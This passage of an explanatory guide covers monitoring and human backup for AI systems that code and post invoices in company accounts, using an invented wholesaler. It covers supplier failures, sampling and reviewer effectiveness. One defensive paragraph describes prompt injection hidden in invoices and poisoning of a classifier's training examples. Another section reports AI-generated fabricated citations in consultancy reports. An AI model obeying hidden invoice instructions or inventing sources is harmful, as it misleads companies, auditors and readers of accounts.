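# Human backup and monitoring for AI in financial reporting

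## How AI is used in accounts and audits, and who answers for the result

Financial reporting turns a company's transactions into accounts that its owners, lenders and tax authorities use. Company staff record sales, purchases and payments and draw up the accounts. An auditor from a separate firm then examines the accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of serious error. Both groups have used software for decades, mostly to sort records and add up figures. In the past few years they have also begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for choices that a bookkeeper or junior auditor used to make, such as which account a cost belongs in.

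The law still holds people responsible for accounts and audits that use AI. Those people therefore need monitoring, a way to tell while the AI runs whether its output is still right. They also need human backup, meaning staff who can take over when the system stops or can no longer be trusted.

### One invoice, from receipt to audit

Aldwick, an invented British wholesaler, has revenue of £400m a year. It receives 12,000 supplier invoices a month, worth £24m in total, or £2,000 each on average. Six accountants keep its books and have five working days after each month ends to finish that month's accounts. An AI system codes the invoices (picks the account each cost belongs in) and posts them (enters them in the company's records) without waiting for an accountant's approval.

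Aldwick's financial year ends on 31 March. On 2 April a roofing contractor emails an invoice for £60,000 for work on a warehouse in March. Software first extracts the details from the invoice, then matches them with Aldwick's purchase order and the warehouse manager's note that the work is finished. *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024), a guide for finance executives from the audit and advisory firm KPMG, lists extracting details from PDFs or scans and matching them with other documents among the common uses of AI.

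Coding comes next, and it takes judgement. If the contractor patched the old roof, the £60,000 is a repair and reduces this year's profit by the full amount. If the contractor built a better roof, the cost becomes part of the building and Aldwick spreads it over many years. The AI codes the cost as "repairs", dates it to March, and posts it to the ledger, the full record of a company's accounting entries from which accountants draw up its accounts. The entry has two sides, adding £60,000 to repair costs and £60,000 to the amount owed to suppliers.

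By then the close is under way. This is the work at the end of a month, quarter or year that turns recorded transactions into finished accounts. Aldwick's five-day close is quick. FloQast (2026), which sells software for the close, found in a survey of US and British finance staff that 57% of closes take seven days or more, and that even the teams with the most advanced use of AI average 6.7 days. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, predicts that AI built into cloud accounting systems will make the close 30% faster by 2028. If that proves right, companies will have less time to notice a failure and work around it.

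Much of the close consists of reconciliation, which means matching the ledger against a separate record, such as a bank statement, and explaining each difference. An Aldwick accountant might compare the amount the ledger shows as owed to the roofer with the roofer's own statement. In 2024, some companies told staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, that they already used generative AI to help prepare reconciliations, according to the accounting news site Going Concern. A language model may also draft the commentary that explains to managers why repair costs exceeded the budget. In the published accounts, the cost of the roof appears only as part of a total for operating costs, and the unpaid bill only as part of a total for money owed.

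The external auditor works back from those totals, chooses entries and asks for the evidence behind them. In the PCAOB's *2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2026), which draws on talks with more than 250 chairs, participants described audit firms using AI and other data tools to test journal entries and do research. So the auditor's AI may select the roof entry for testing after Aldwick's AI created it.

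### Rules, classifiers, language models and agents

Several kinds of software do this work, and they go wrong in different ways, though Aldwick's staff would probably call all of them "the AI".

Fixed-rule automation follows written instructions. A rule might approve any invoice within 2% of its purchase order. KPMG's examples include bots that post recurring journal entries and tools that match customers' payments to their bills. The same input always gives the same output, and a person can read the rule to see why.

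Developers train a machine-learning classifier on past examples, such as three years of invoices that accountants coded by hand, rather than giving it written rules. The classifier assigns each new invoice to the account that best fits the pattern, usually with a score showing how well it fits. It tends to do well on invoices that resemble the old ones, but it may give a new kind of purchase the wrong code with a high score.

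Language models generate text from patterns in very large bodies of writing. They can handle a new invoice layout or draft a note to the accounts, but they can also invent a figure or leave out a condition. They do not always give the same answer to the same question. ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* describes a poll of 270 chief financial officers by Datarails, a finance software company, in which 56% said AI had given colleagues different answers from the same prompt and data.

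An AI agent pursues a set goal through several steps and can act in other software. It is usually built around a language model, which may call on rules and classifiers. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator, warns that an error too small to matter in one component can grow as others process it. The guidance defines the human in the loop as a person who directs, authorises or reviews the system's actions or outputs while it runs. With an agent, that person may be involved only at a few chosen points.

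How much the software may do on its own matters at least as much as what kind it is. In KPMG's example of reviewing who can log in to a system, a rule-based tool lists unusual cases for a person to decide, while an AI tool could also remove someone's access without approval.

BDO's *Reviewing AI in Finance Processes*, advice from another audit firm, applies the same idea to invoices. In the traditional process, one person prepares the entry and a second person posts it. If AI drafts the entry and the preparer reviews and submits it, two people have still seen it by the time it is posted, and BDO thinks a traditional audit approach may often be enough. If the AI both drafts and submits the entry, only the second person is left to review it, and the auditor may need to test the system itself. Aldwick goes further than any of BDO's cases because its AI also posts entries, so the roof entry is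 in the ledger before any accountant has seen it.

### Internal control and materiality

Internal control over financial reporting is the set of procedures meant to stop a wrong entry from making the published accounts wrong. They include reconciliations, approval limits and the rule that whoever sets up a supplier cannot also pay it. Together they give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable, which is a high standard but falls short of certainty.

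Most large companies organise these procedures around a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which five US accounting and finance associations set up. The framework has five components. The control environment covers who has authority and whether the company holds them to account. Risk assessment identifies what could make the accounts wrong. Control activities are the checks themselves. Information and communication gets the right facts to the people who need them, and monitoring activities test whether the other four still work. An AI that posts invoices affects all five, so a company that checks the AI's output but never decides who owns the system has dealt only with control activities.

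Materiality is the size above which an error could change the decisions of people who use the accounts. For Aldwick it is £2m, which is half of one per cent of revenue, or the value of a thousand average invoices. A smaller error can still matter if it hides a fraud, for example, and small errors add up. Aldwick's suppliers bill it £288m a year, so errors in the same direction become material once they total about 0.7% of that sum. A single system that codes every invoice can make the same mistake on all of them, whereas six accountants make plenty of mistakes but rarely all make the same one.

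A material weakness is a control fault that creates a reasonable possibility that a material error will not be prevented or detected. If nobody at Aldwick could detect the AI miscoding £2m of costs, the company would have a material weakness even in a year when the AI coded everything correctly.

### Who answers for the accounts

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes individual executives responsible for financial reporting. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify in each quarterly and annual report that, to their knowledge, the accounts fairly present the company's financial condition. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls. Section 404 requires management to assess those controls every year, and management cannot conclude that they are effective if there is even one material weakness.

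Sampath (2026), in *When AI Writes the Number, Who Has a Reasonable Basis to Certify*, argues that AI weakens the basis for that signature. Officers never checked every entry, but they could rely on a chain of people who could each explain their work. A language model cannot account for its reasoning as a controller (the head of a company's accounting) can, which leaves a gap in the chain. When auditors ask who monitors the accuracy of a tool that proposes entries, Sampath writes, finance says it is IT's job and IT says it is the supplier's. He proposes that finance set the tool's thresholds and own its documentation. This is a consultant's opinion, but the Act does require officers to vouch for the controls, even though they need not understand every program in the ledger. It is hard to see how anyone could vouch for the controls on a system that no one in finance can explain.

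British law reaches much the same result through the board. Under the Companies Act 2006, a company must keep adequate accounting records, and its directors may not approve accounts unless satisfied that they give a true and fair view. Those duties still apply in full even though Aldwick bought its invoice system from somebody else and the system was down in the first week of April.

The auditor answers for whether the audit gave reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement from error or fraud. The partner in charge and the firm share that responsibility. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that "the human auditor is always accountable". Similarly, the US regulator said in 2024 that it expected supervisors to review AI-assisted work as diligently as any other work.

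A company and its auditor cannot rely on each other for backup. US law makes a listed company's audit committee, a group of independent directors, responsible for overseeing the auditor, and it forbids the auditor to keep the client's books. If a listed company's invoice system fails during the close, the company cannot ask its audit firm to post the backlog and must find backup elsewhere.

### How widely finance teams and auditors use AI

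Estimates of the share of finance teams using AI range from about one in eight to nearly all, depending on who ran the survey and what counted as use. Gartner's *Finance AI Adoption Remains Steady in 2025* (2025) gives the most consistent series, with 37% of finance functions using AI in 2023, 58% in 2024 and 59% in 2025, when 183 finance leaders responded. Among those users, 49% applied it to finding and organising knowledge, 37% to supplier invoices and payments, and 34% to spotting errors and anomalies.

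Surveys from 2026 give more extreme figures, though many come from companies with something to sell. Nearly all of the finance chiefs in the Datarails poll used AI in some way. Accounting Seed (2026), which sells accounting software to smaller businesses, found only 12% of finance teams actively using it. The two polls covered different sorts of company, and "in some way" can include very light use. In FloQast's survey, 85% of accounting teams call AI a strategic priority, but only 10% use it extensively. An undated Gartner page for financial controllers reports that only 4% of finance teams are past the pilot stage. So some use of AI is now normal in a finance department, but a company like Aldwick, where AI posts entries unaided, is well ahead of most.

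Companies' controls over AI have lagged behind their use of it. In spring 2026 the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents US audit firms, surveyed hundreds of audit partners, who know their clients from the inside but whose firms also sell advice on AI. CAQ's *Three Trends Shaping Business Strategy in 2026* (2026) reports that 6% said their largest client had advanced governance of AI. Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI And What It Means* adds that 46% put that client at an early, essentially reactive stage. The most common complaint about AI-related controls, made by 33% of the partners, was a lack of expertise inside the company. These clients are large public companies, and smaller ones are unlikely to do better.

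Audit firms have moved quickly since 2024, when the PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) described generative AI in audits and reporting as "in its early stages". In April 2026 EY (2026), one of the four largest firms, announced that it was building AI agents into the platform its 130,000 audit staff use on 160,000 audits, and that it expected them to support every audit activity by 2028. Those totals don't show how many audits have relied on an agent's work. Adoption is less even outside the largest firms, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft sees much of the wider market still waiting to invest heavily. IT Brief New Zealand's *Audit firms embed AI while tightening validation controls* (2026) covered a survey of more than 1,000 audit and accounting professionals that put AI use at 66%, but that figure included firms with only a pilot, and an audit software company paid for the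 research.

Companies' internal auditors, who report to management and the board, also use AI. Gartner (2026) polled 161 heads of internal audit in May 2026 and found that 93% reported some use, while 60% of audit functions had no formal AI strategy.

### Stoppage, unnoticed error and manipulation

A system like Aldwick's can fail in three ways, and a plan for one does little for the others.

The AI can stop working because the supplier has an outage, a login expires, or an update breaks the link to the ledger. People notice quickly, because invoices pile up at about 570 every working day. If the AI went down for the last five working days of the year, about 2,900 invoices worth £5.7m would be missing from the ledger, and accounts drawn up without them would understate Aldwick's debts by nearly three times the materiality figure. The company would then need enough people who know how to code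 invoices, and a way to estimate the value of any invoices they cannot process in time.

The AI can also keep running but make mistakes. Suppose that after an update it starts to record £200,000 of repairs a month as improvements to buildings, or one pound in every 120 it handles. No alarm sounds, the ledger balances, and after ten months Aldwick has overstated its profit by about £2m, before depreciation. Sampath describes a milder case from a client, where payments met every rule in an automated approval system but the data was wrong, so the company overpaid some vendors and underpaid others. Spare staff would not have helped, because nobody knew there was anything to take over. Only a comparison with an independent record could have exposed the error, and someone would then have to find and correct every entry it affected.

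Someone could also manipulate the AI. A fraudster might hide text in an invoice that a person would not see but that a language model could process as an instruction. An insider could alter a supplier's bank details or feed the classifier false examples. Several of the audit committee chairs who spoke to the PCAOB said they routinely discuss management override, where a senior person bypasses the controls. A manager with the right access could do this by having the AI post false entries under its own login. The wrong entries may look just like those from an honest fault, but somebody chose them, perhaps to stay below the level at which anyone checks, and may have changed the logs as well. Aldwick would have to cut off access and preserve the evidence before it corrected anything, and it could not safely rebuild its accounts from records that the same person could reach.

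## Finding where the accounts depend on a single system or supplier

Aldwick cannot prepare for a stoppage or an unnoticed error until its managers know which components the invoice system needs to run. They control some of these components, but the rest belong to other companies, several of which have no contract with Aldwick. A component is a single point of failure if losing it alone would stop the whole process. Managers can find these points by drawing up a dependency map, which lists every use of AI in the accounts and the components each one needs.

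### Listing and classifying the AI

Mapping these dependencies starts with an inventory of AI uses. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) advises companies to list current and planned uses, and to survey staff periodically for unapproved tools. Each entry records an owner, an objective, the data sources, the model, where it runs, how critical it is and which other systems it depends on. In the sample entry, the payables team owns a tool of "moderate" criticality that extracts details from suppliers' PDFs using OpenAI's GPT-4o on a private cloud. BDO's *AI in Financial Reporting* suggests also recording which decisions the tool influences and how people review its output.

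COSO then sorts the uses into eight types by what the system does, because product names change too often to be useful. The table applies these types to Aldwick.

| Type of use | Example at Aldwick | If it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Extracts the supplier, date and amount from an emailed invoice | Accountants would key in about 570 invoices a day |
| Data transformation and integration | Converts suppliers' product names into Aldwick's own categories | Many invoices would no longer match their purchase orders |
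| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Codes and posts invoices | New bills would be missing from the ledger |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Chases warehouse managers for missing delivery notes | Unmatched invoices would pile up |
| Judgment, forecasting, and insight generation | Estimates bills that have not arrived by month end | Accountants would make the estimates |
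| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Flags possible duplicate invoices | Aldwick might pay some bills twice |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Summarises changes to accounting standards | Staff would read the standards themselves |
| Human–AI collaboration | Helps an accountant draft a note on repair costs | The accountant would write it alone |

Aldwick bought its invoice system as one product, but the system falls under the first three types and needs an entry for each. The guidance leaves out bots that follow fixed rules. A dependency map should still include them, because a bot that downloads bank statements can delay a reconciliation as easily as a language model can.

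Dependencies can be ranked roughly by how soon a loss would matter. Aldwick could go a month without help in drafting notes, but at the year end, two days of unposted invoices would exceed the £2m materiality figure. A failure of the duplicate check would be harder to spot because the rest of the process would carry on as usual. Nobody might notice until a supplier returned a duplicate payment.

### Tracing what each use needs

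The simplest way to trace the components is to follow one invoice. The roofer's bill arrives in a mailbox that Aldwick rents from an email provider. The invoice vendor's software, which runs on a cloud company's servers, collects the bill. If the layout is unfamiliar, the software calls a language model from another company. The software also needs Aldwick's list of approved suppliers, the purchase orders and a working link to the ledger. The accountants reach all of this through one login service.

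Some of these companies won't appear in any contract that Aldwick has signed. Vendors that process personal data for British customers have to tell those customers about subcontractors who also handle the data, so the vendor's published list of "subprocessors" is often the quickest way to find the cloud company and the model supplier. Aldwick may not be able to tell from the list when either of them changes something. COSO notes that buying AI from a vendor, in whatever form, limits what the customer can see of model updates and the vendor's own controls.

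The map should also include people. At Aldwick, one accountant set up the system and remembers why invoices from certain suppliers go to unusual accounts. The section on keeping staff able to do the work describes what happened when a firm that researchers call AccComp lost an employee like this.

The next step is to remove each component on paper and work out what stops. COSO recommends asking "What if…" questions for this purpose and recording the answers for auditors to use later. If the language model becomes unavailable, Aldwick's system may still handle familiar invoices and queue the rest. If the vendor fails, coding and posting stop, but the accountants can still enter invoices in the ledger themselves. Losing the login service is worse than either, because it would stop the AI and also prevent the accountants from opening the ledger to take over.

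A component can also keep running on old information. In one of COSO's illustrations, a data feed stopped updating after its vendor changed an interface, and the AI went on producing market summaries that omitted a major competitor's new product. At Aldwick, the equivalent would be a purchase-order feed that stopped updating on 20 March. The system would reject valid invoices for any order placed since then, or match them to the wrong orders. So for each component, the managers need to ask what would happen if it stopped and what would happen if it kept running on old data.

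A review on paper finds only the dependencies that somebody thought of. Switching off a component for a morning mid-month, when little is due, will usually reveal a few more.

### Four suppliers that stopped

Bench, a Vancouver company, kept the books of small American businesses. On Friday 27 December 2024, it posted a closure notice on its website and emailed its customers, according to Daily Hive's *Canadian fintech startup Bench announces abrupt closure* (2024). The article also reports that many customers were angry to hear of it just before tax season. They had no warning and could not log in that day. Bench later told them they could retrieve their records from 30 December until 7 March, TechBullion reported.

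A buyer came forward within three days of Bench's shutdown. PYMNTS's *SMB Platform Bench Acquired by Employer.com 3 Days After Shutdown* says that the buyer, a personnel software company, would let customers keep the service or take their data elsewhere. But Pilot, a competitor of Bench, said that by 3 January customers had to consent to the transfer of their data to Employer.com before they could download it. Bench had debts of more than $65m when it filed for bankruptcy in early 2025, according to the company research service Sacra, and a Canadian court approved the sale that March.

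*Cloud accounting software* (2025), an article from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, reports that about 35,000 US businesses had used Bench before it failed. Asked what would happen to customers' data if a British vendor failed in the same way, Kevin Hart, who heads a trade body for business software, said that "there's currently no protection" and that the buyer bears the risk. Aldwick would have only the protections in its contract, and the section on closing the books when the system is down covers those terms.

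Bench combined its own automation with human bookkeepers (SiliconANGLE, 2024), so its closure is mainly a case of a bookkeeping service running out of money. Botkeeper is closer to Aldwick's situation. Botkeeper's *AI Accounting, Built for Accounting Firms* claims more than 200 accounting firms as customers, with over 5,000 business clients between them, and says its AI posts straight to the ledger when confidence is high. Botkeeper's founder, Enrico Palmerino, announced on 7 February 2026 that the company was closing.

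Customers again had no warning. In the statement quoted in *Botkeeper is Closing Its Doors* (Bramwell, 2026), Palmerino wrote that consolidation among his largest clients had changed the company's prospects within weeks, and that he could not say so sooner because he was in confidential talks with lenders and possible buyers. Most suppliers in trouble will face the same pressure to keep quiet, so a customer who waits for the supplier to announce a problem may be the last to hear of it.

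This time, customers could still access their records. Double, another competitor, wrote that the customer portals remained open and that Botkeeper had advised users to download their data by 20 February, which gave them 13 days. Bramwell reported in *Xendoo Buys Botkeeper Infinite* (2026) that Xendoo, an online bookkeeping company, had bought the platform by the end of the month. Palmerino told Accounting Today, in *Botkeeper Infinite acquired by Xendoo, platform will live again*, that the software had stayed on throughout. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the same interview describes the two weeks before as "carnage" for the staff.

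According to Uplinq, which also sells bookkeeping software, Botkeeper's help pages describe how to export transactions as spreadsheet files and download dashboards. But Uplinq notes that the closure statement gave no date for deleting customers' data or switching the platform off, so customers could not tell from the statement how long they had to export their records.

A cyberattack can stop a financially healthy supplier. On 6 May 2019 Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch publisher and software company, found malware on its network and took many of its systems offline, including the CCH tax and accounting software on which many American accounting firms relied. The firms had no notice, and many could not reach their clients' tax files for some days, shortly before a filing deadline on 15 May. Service returned in stages. An AI vendor could have to shut its systems down for the same reason, although AI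 played no part in this outage.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 began further up the supply chain. Anthropic, an American AI company, released the language model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21pm in Washington, it received a US government order, citing national security, to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling the model for every customer. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Aldwick would have lost access even with such a check, because its British accountants are foreign nationals under the order.

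The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned worldwide on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The interruption lasted about 18 days, and longer for customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The model returned with a stricter safety filter, which blocks more harmless coding requests and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8. An accountant using Fable 5 to correct a reconciliation script could therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, although they would see a notice.

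The order probably did little damage to anyone's accounts, because few companies could have come to rely on a three-day-old model and Anthropic's other models kept working. The same order against a model in use for a year would have been far more disruptive. By contrast, when a supplier retires a model on an announced date, customers have time to test its replacement, as the section on monitoring discusses.

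In the two cases that involved AI, Botkeeper and Fable 5, neither supplier stopped because its AI had got the accounts wrong. Palmerino claimed 98% accuracy in the statement announcing Botkeeper's closure, so even good accuracy tests would not have warned his customers. In *Why Botkeeper went out of business* (2026), a former employee told CFO Brew that there had been signs of trouble for a couple of years, such as layoffs and a lower profile in the market. Botkeeper had raised nearly $90m, and he cautioned buyers against treating venture capital as proof of a workable product.

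### Why a second supplier may not be a backup

A second supplier doesn't protect against the failure of a system that both suppliers depend on. If Aldwick signed up with a second invoice service that used the same language model as the first, a suspension like that of Fable 5 would stop both. Buying the model by another route wouldn't help either. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* shows that customers who reached the model through Vercel's gateway, a single connection to models from many companies, also lost access. The two services might also share a cloud company, and at Aldwick they would certainly share the login service, the supplier list and the ledger.

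Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both a system and its backup. Suppose instead that the two services' outages are independent, and each service is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. The chance that both are down at a given moment is then 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025. Over 8,760 hours, that comes to about 13 minutes a year, which Aldwick would hardly notice.

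Now suppose that 10% of each service's downtime comes from causes that stop both. The standard formula, which reliability engineers first used for nuclear plants, is

P(both down) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Here q is the share of time each service is down, and β (beta) is the part of that downtime that comes from shared causes. The first term is 0.1 × 0.005, or about 4.4 hours a year. The second term covers independent outages that overlap, and adds about 11 minutes. Both services are therefore down at the same time for about 4.6 hours a year, 21 times as long as in the first calculation.

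Nearly all of that time comes from the first term, so adding a third service exposed to the same shared causes would save Aldwick only about 11 minutes a year. Cutting the shared part from 10% to 5%, perhaps by choosing a second vendor that uses a different model and a different cloud, would save more than two hours.

The formula's assumptions rarely hold exactly. It assumes that the two services are equally reliable, that a shared cause stops both for the same period, and that all other outages are independent. It also assumes that Aldwick can switch instantly, which is optimistic. A new service needs the supplier list and some past coding before it is useful, and switching in the middle of the close could post the same invoice twice. The 10% is an illustration. Aldwick would have to guess its own figure from the map by counting how many components the two services share and how often each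 has failed.

Averages also hide how long each outage lasts and when it happens. At 0.5% downtime, the 18 days without Fable 5 would use up about ten years' allowance. And 4.6 hours a year could mean many outages of a few minutes each, or one lost afternoon every year or so, which might fall on the last day of the close.

The calculation covers only whether the services are running. Two services built on the same model may also make the same mistake on the same invoice. COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent models to catch errors, but that comparison is much less useful if both products use the same model.

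### One platform or several

There is a good case against Aldwick buying each part of its system from a different company to avoid the danger of shared components. David Cieslak, an accountant and software specialist, told CFO Brew that buyers should avoid a "frankensolution" made of so many products that it becomes fragile. A single platform usually costs less than several licences. It also applies the same coding rules everywhere and needs fewer links between programs.

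A second supplier helps only when it can do the same job as the first. If a company splits its invoice process among five vendors to avoid depending on one, and each vendor does a different job, then each is a single point of failure because the process needs all five. If each vendor's product is down 0.5% of the time and their outages are independent, the process is down about 2.5% of the time, or roughly 217 hours a year. A single platform as reliable as any one of those products would be down about 44 hours a year.

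If one platform holds the ledger, codes the invoices and runs the reconciliations, an outage stops both the work and the checks on that work. Bench's customers relied on one company for their books, their bookkeepers and the only convenient copy of their records. A large platform is less likely than Bench to run out of money, but the CCH outage shows that malware can still take down a large one. A company with everything on one platform will also find it hard to leave when the price goes up.

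No single customer can solve the problem of supplier concentration, either. In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, named dependence on a few suppliers as one of the main risks of AI. In its October 2025 follow-up, the Board used generative AI as a case study and examined the layers beneath a finished product, including chips, cloud computing and models. It found that most regulators were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked good data. The Board is concerned with banks and insurers, but the vendors that serve a wholesaler like Aldwick often buy from the same few companies.

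Human backup is also less reliable when many companies depend on the same supplier. Aldwick could probably hire temporary bookkeepers if only its own system failed in the first week of April, but if a popular model or cloud service failed that week, hundreds of companies would be calling the same temp agencies. The accounting firms that used CCH all lost it at the same time, so they could not easily have passed work to one another. The dependency map should therefore include temporary staff and note who else would want them.

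For a company with six accountants, one platform for the daily work is probably the better choice. Aldwick has nobody to spare to maintain a second invoice service, and without maintenance it probably wouldn't work when needed. The money would be better spent on a regular copy of the ledger and the original invoices, kept with a different company and behind a different login, and on at least one check that doesn't run on the platform. A larger group that cannot tolerate a day's delay may want a second invoice service too. Before signing, it should ask both vendors which model and which cloud they use, and it should ask again every year because either vendor may change them without telling anyone.

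## Deciding what people must check, and whether the check works

An Aldwick accountant might need five minutes to compare one invoice with its purchase order and delivery note. At that speed, checking all 12,000 invoices would take 1,000 hours a month. The six accountants have about 950 working hours a month between them, and they must also keep the rest of the books. Aldwick's managers must therefore choose which entries a person will check and find out whether the checking catches errors.

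### Four ways to check an entry

Approval before posting can keep an error out of the ledger. But even at one minute per invoice, which is hardly long enough to open the purchase order, it would take 200 hours a month. It makes most sense where a mistake is hard to undo. Aldwick can move a cost to the right account next month, but it may never recover money paid into a fraudster's bank account.

Checking a sample of entries after posting takes far less work than checking every entry. An accountant checks, say, 600 of the month's invoices and uses the result to judge the rest. Errors outside the sample stay in the ledger, so sampling shows how well the AI is working but corrects few of its mistakes. It suits small, similar entries that are easy to reverse.

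With review by exception, people see only the entries the software could not match or gave a low confidence score. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that stores a score for each item it extracts from a document, so auditors can set thresholds according to risk. But a wrong entry with a high score never reaches a reviewer. Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager at Ooredoo Qatar, argues in a magazine published by the accountancy body ACCA that companies need two reviews, one of the transactions the AI could not match and another to find errors among those it matched with high confidence.

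In full re-performance, an accountant redoes the work from the original documents without seeing the AI's answer, then compares the two results. It is slow, but it is the best check on a judgement, because a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may find reasons to agree with it.

The choice depends on the size of the entry, how easily the company can reverse it and how much judgement it takes. The £60,000 roof invoice is only 3% of Aldwick's materiality figure, and Aldwick could recode it at any time before publishing its accounts. But the line between a repair and an improvement is a matter of judgement, so an accountant should approve the entry before the AI posts it. A £90 bill for printer paper can take its chance in the sample. Aldwick might divide the work like this:

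| Entry | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New supplier, or new bank details for an old one | Approval before posting and payment | Aldwick may not get the money back |
| Building work over £10,000 | Approval before posting | Repair or improvement is a judgement |
| No matching order, or a low confidence score | Review by exception | The AI has the least to go on |
| Year-end estimate of bills not yet received | Full re-performance | The sum is large and no document settles it |
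| Everything else | Monthly sample after posting | Errors are small and easy to correct |

Some AI output needs no human check. The web version of the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* carries a warning that an AI tool converted it from a PDF and that nobody has verified the conversion. That is reasonable for a web page that refers readers to an official version, but it would be unacceptable for a set of accounts.

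### What a sample can find

Suppose the AI codes 2% of Aldwick's invoices wrongly. That is 240 invoices a month, worth £480,000 at the average of £2,000 each. If every error changed profit in the same direction, the total would pass the £2m materiality figure in the fifth month.

A random sample of 600 invoices takes 50 hours to check and should contain about 12 of the errors. But a reviewer who spots 70% of errors will find only about eight, and a controller who scales up from eight in 600 will estimate 160 errors a month when there are 240. To get a fair estimate, the controller has to divide that figure by the share of errors the reviewer spots.

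The chance of finding at least one error is

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If 1% of invoices are wrong, a reviewer who spots every error must check a sample of 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A reviewer who spots 70% of errors must check 427.

The formula assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to spot every error, which is seldom true. If the AI gives a plausible reason for treating repairs as improvements, a reviewer may accept it every time. For those errors d is then zero, and no sample is large enough to catch them.

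Aldwick can estimate d by adding known errors to a test batch and counting how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 14 out of 20, the estimate is 70%, but with so few errors the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, so the company should repeat the test and pool the results. The controller should also question a monthly sample in which the reviewer finds no errors. If 2% of invoices are wrong and the reviewer spots 70% of errors, the chance of finding none in 600 invoices is about one in 5,000, so a clean sample means either that the AI is much more accurate than assumed or that the reviewer is not checking properly.

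A random sample of invoices is also a poor way to find a few large errors. In the first section's example, the AI recorded £200,000 of repairs a month as improvements to buildings. If that sum were made up of 100 average invoices, a sample of 600 would contain about five of them, but if it were made up of four invoices of £50,000, the sample would miss all four about 81% of the time.

Auditors deal with this through monetary unit sampling, which selects pounds rather than invoices. Aldwick's invoices total £24m a month, so 600 selections means taking every 40,000th pound and checking the invoice it belongs to. Any invoice of £40,000 or more is certain to be in the sample, including the roofer's and all four of the £50,000 ones. But the sample misses most small entries. An invoice the AI recorded as £600 instead of £60,000 has a 1.5% chance of selection, and one it never recorded has none.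 To find those errors, an accountant has to start from suppliers' statements and look for the matching entries in the ledger.

### What a reviewer needs to see and record

A ticked "approved" box shows only that somebody clicked it. In 2013 the PCAOB's staff warned audit firms that a sign-off by itself is little or no evidence that a review works. A company that wants to rely on human review, or wants its auditor to, has to keep a record of what the reviewer did.

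The reviewer needs the original documents as well as the AI's summary of them. For the roof, these are the invoice, the purchase order, the warehouse manager's note and the contractor's specification, which is the only one that shows whether the new roof is better than the old one. The reviewer also needs the code that the AI chose, its confidence score and Aldwick's own policy on repairs. In its guidance for auditors, the FRC wants reviewers to ask whether the output is complete, accurate, internally consistent and consistent with what they know of the business. It adds that they may have to form their own view first and then compare the output with it.

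Aldwick could record its checks to the standard that American auditors must meet. An experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to tell from their working papers what the team did, what evidence it obtained, what it concluded, and who did and reviewed the work and when. A note on the roof work might read: "Repair. Specification shows like-for-like replacement of felt, no added insulation. Agreed to purchase order and completion note of 28 March." With the reviewer's name, the date and the version of the AI system added, somebody else could repeat the check. The version is needed because a supplier's update can change how the system codes later roof work.

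AI-written text needs a slightly different review, because there may be no purchase order to compare it with. Ghani's minimum review includes marking which parts AI wrote, checking the inputs and sources by hand, and testing whether the figures make sense together.

### The US$200bn figure at EY Canada

In late 2025, EY Canada published a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes, credited to two partners and a senior manager. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that more than half of the titles in the report's source list matched no real source and that almost all the web links were broken or fake. GPTZero sells the software it used for this analysis, but says an employee also checked the results by hand. EY has since removed the report from its website, according to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*.

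The "US$200bn error" that Ghani attributes to EY was a contradiction in a marketing report, not an error in a company's accounts. International Accounting Bulletin, citing the Financial Times, reported that EY's consultants had used the report to promote their cybersecurity services.

According to the executive summary, the worldwide market for loyalty points was worth $200bn and customers left 30% to 50% of points unused. That would make the unused points worth $60bn to $100bn. But page 10 valued the unused points alone at $200bn, which would require a total market of at least $400bn. A reviewer could have found the contradiction using only the report and a calculator. The report also described an 89% increase in fraud as the change since 2019 on one page and as the change over a single year on another.

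The false sources needed a different check. GPTZero traced a citation of a non-existent McKinsey report to a blog post published six months earlier, which made almost the same claim about $200bn of idle points and cited the same report. A reviewer who searched the web for support would have found the blog post and might have stopped there. The reviewer would have discovered that the report didn't exist only by trying to open it.

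Ghani assumes that EY did review the report, but that the review was vague. He may well be right, although GPTZero's investigation does not show who reviewed it or how. Three people put their names to the report, which was not enough to prevent the failure. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, describes a similar failure at Deloitte's Australian firm, which had to refund part of its fee for a government report after a researcher noticed hallucinations.

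Outsiders caught both firms because the reports were public. Apart from the auditor, nobody outside Aldwick can read its ledger, so the company cannot rely on the public to find what its reviewers miss.

### Why reviewers trust AI too much, or too little

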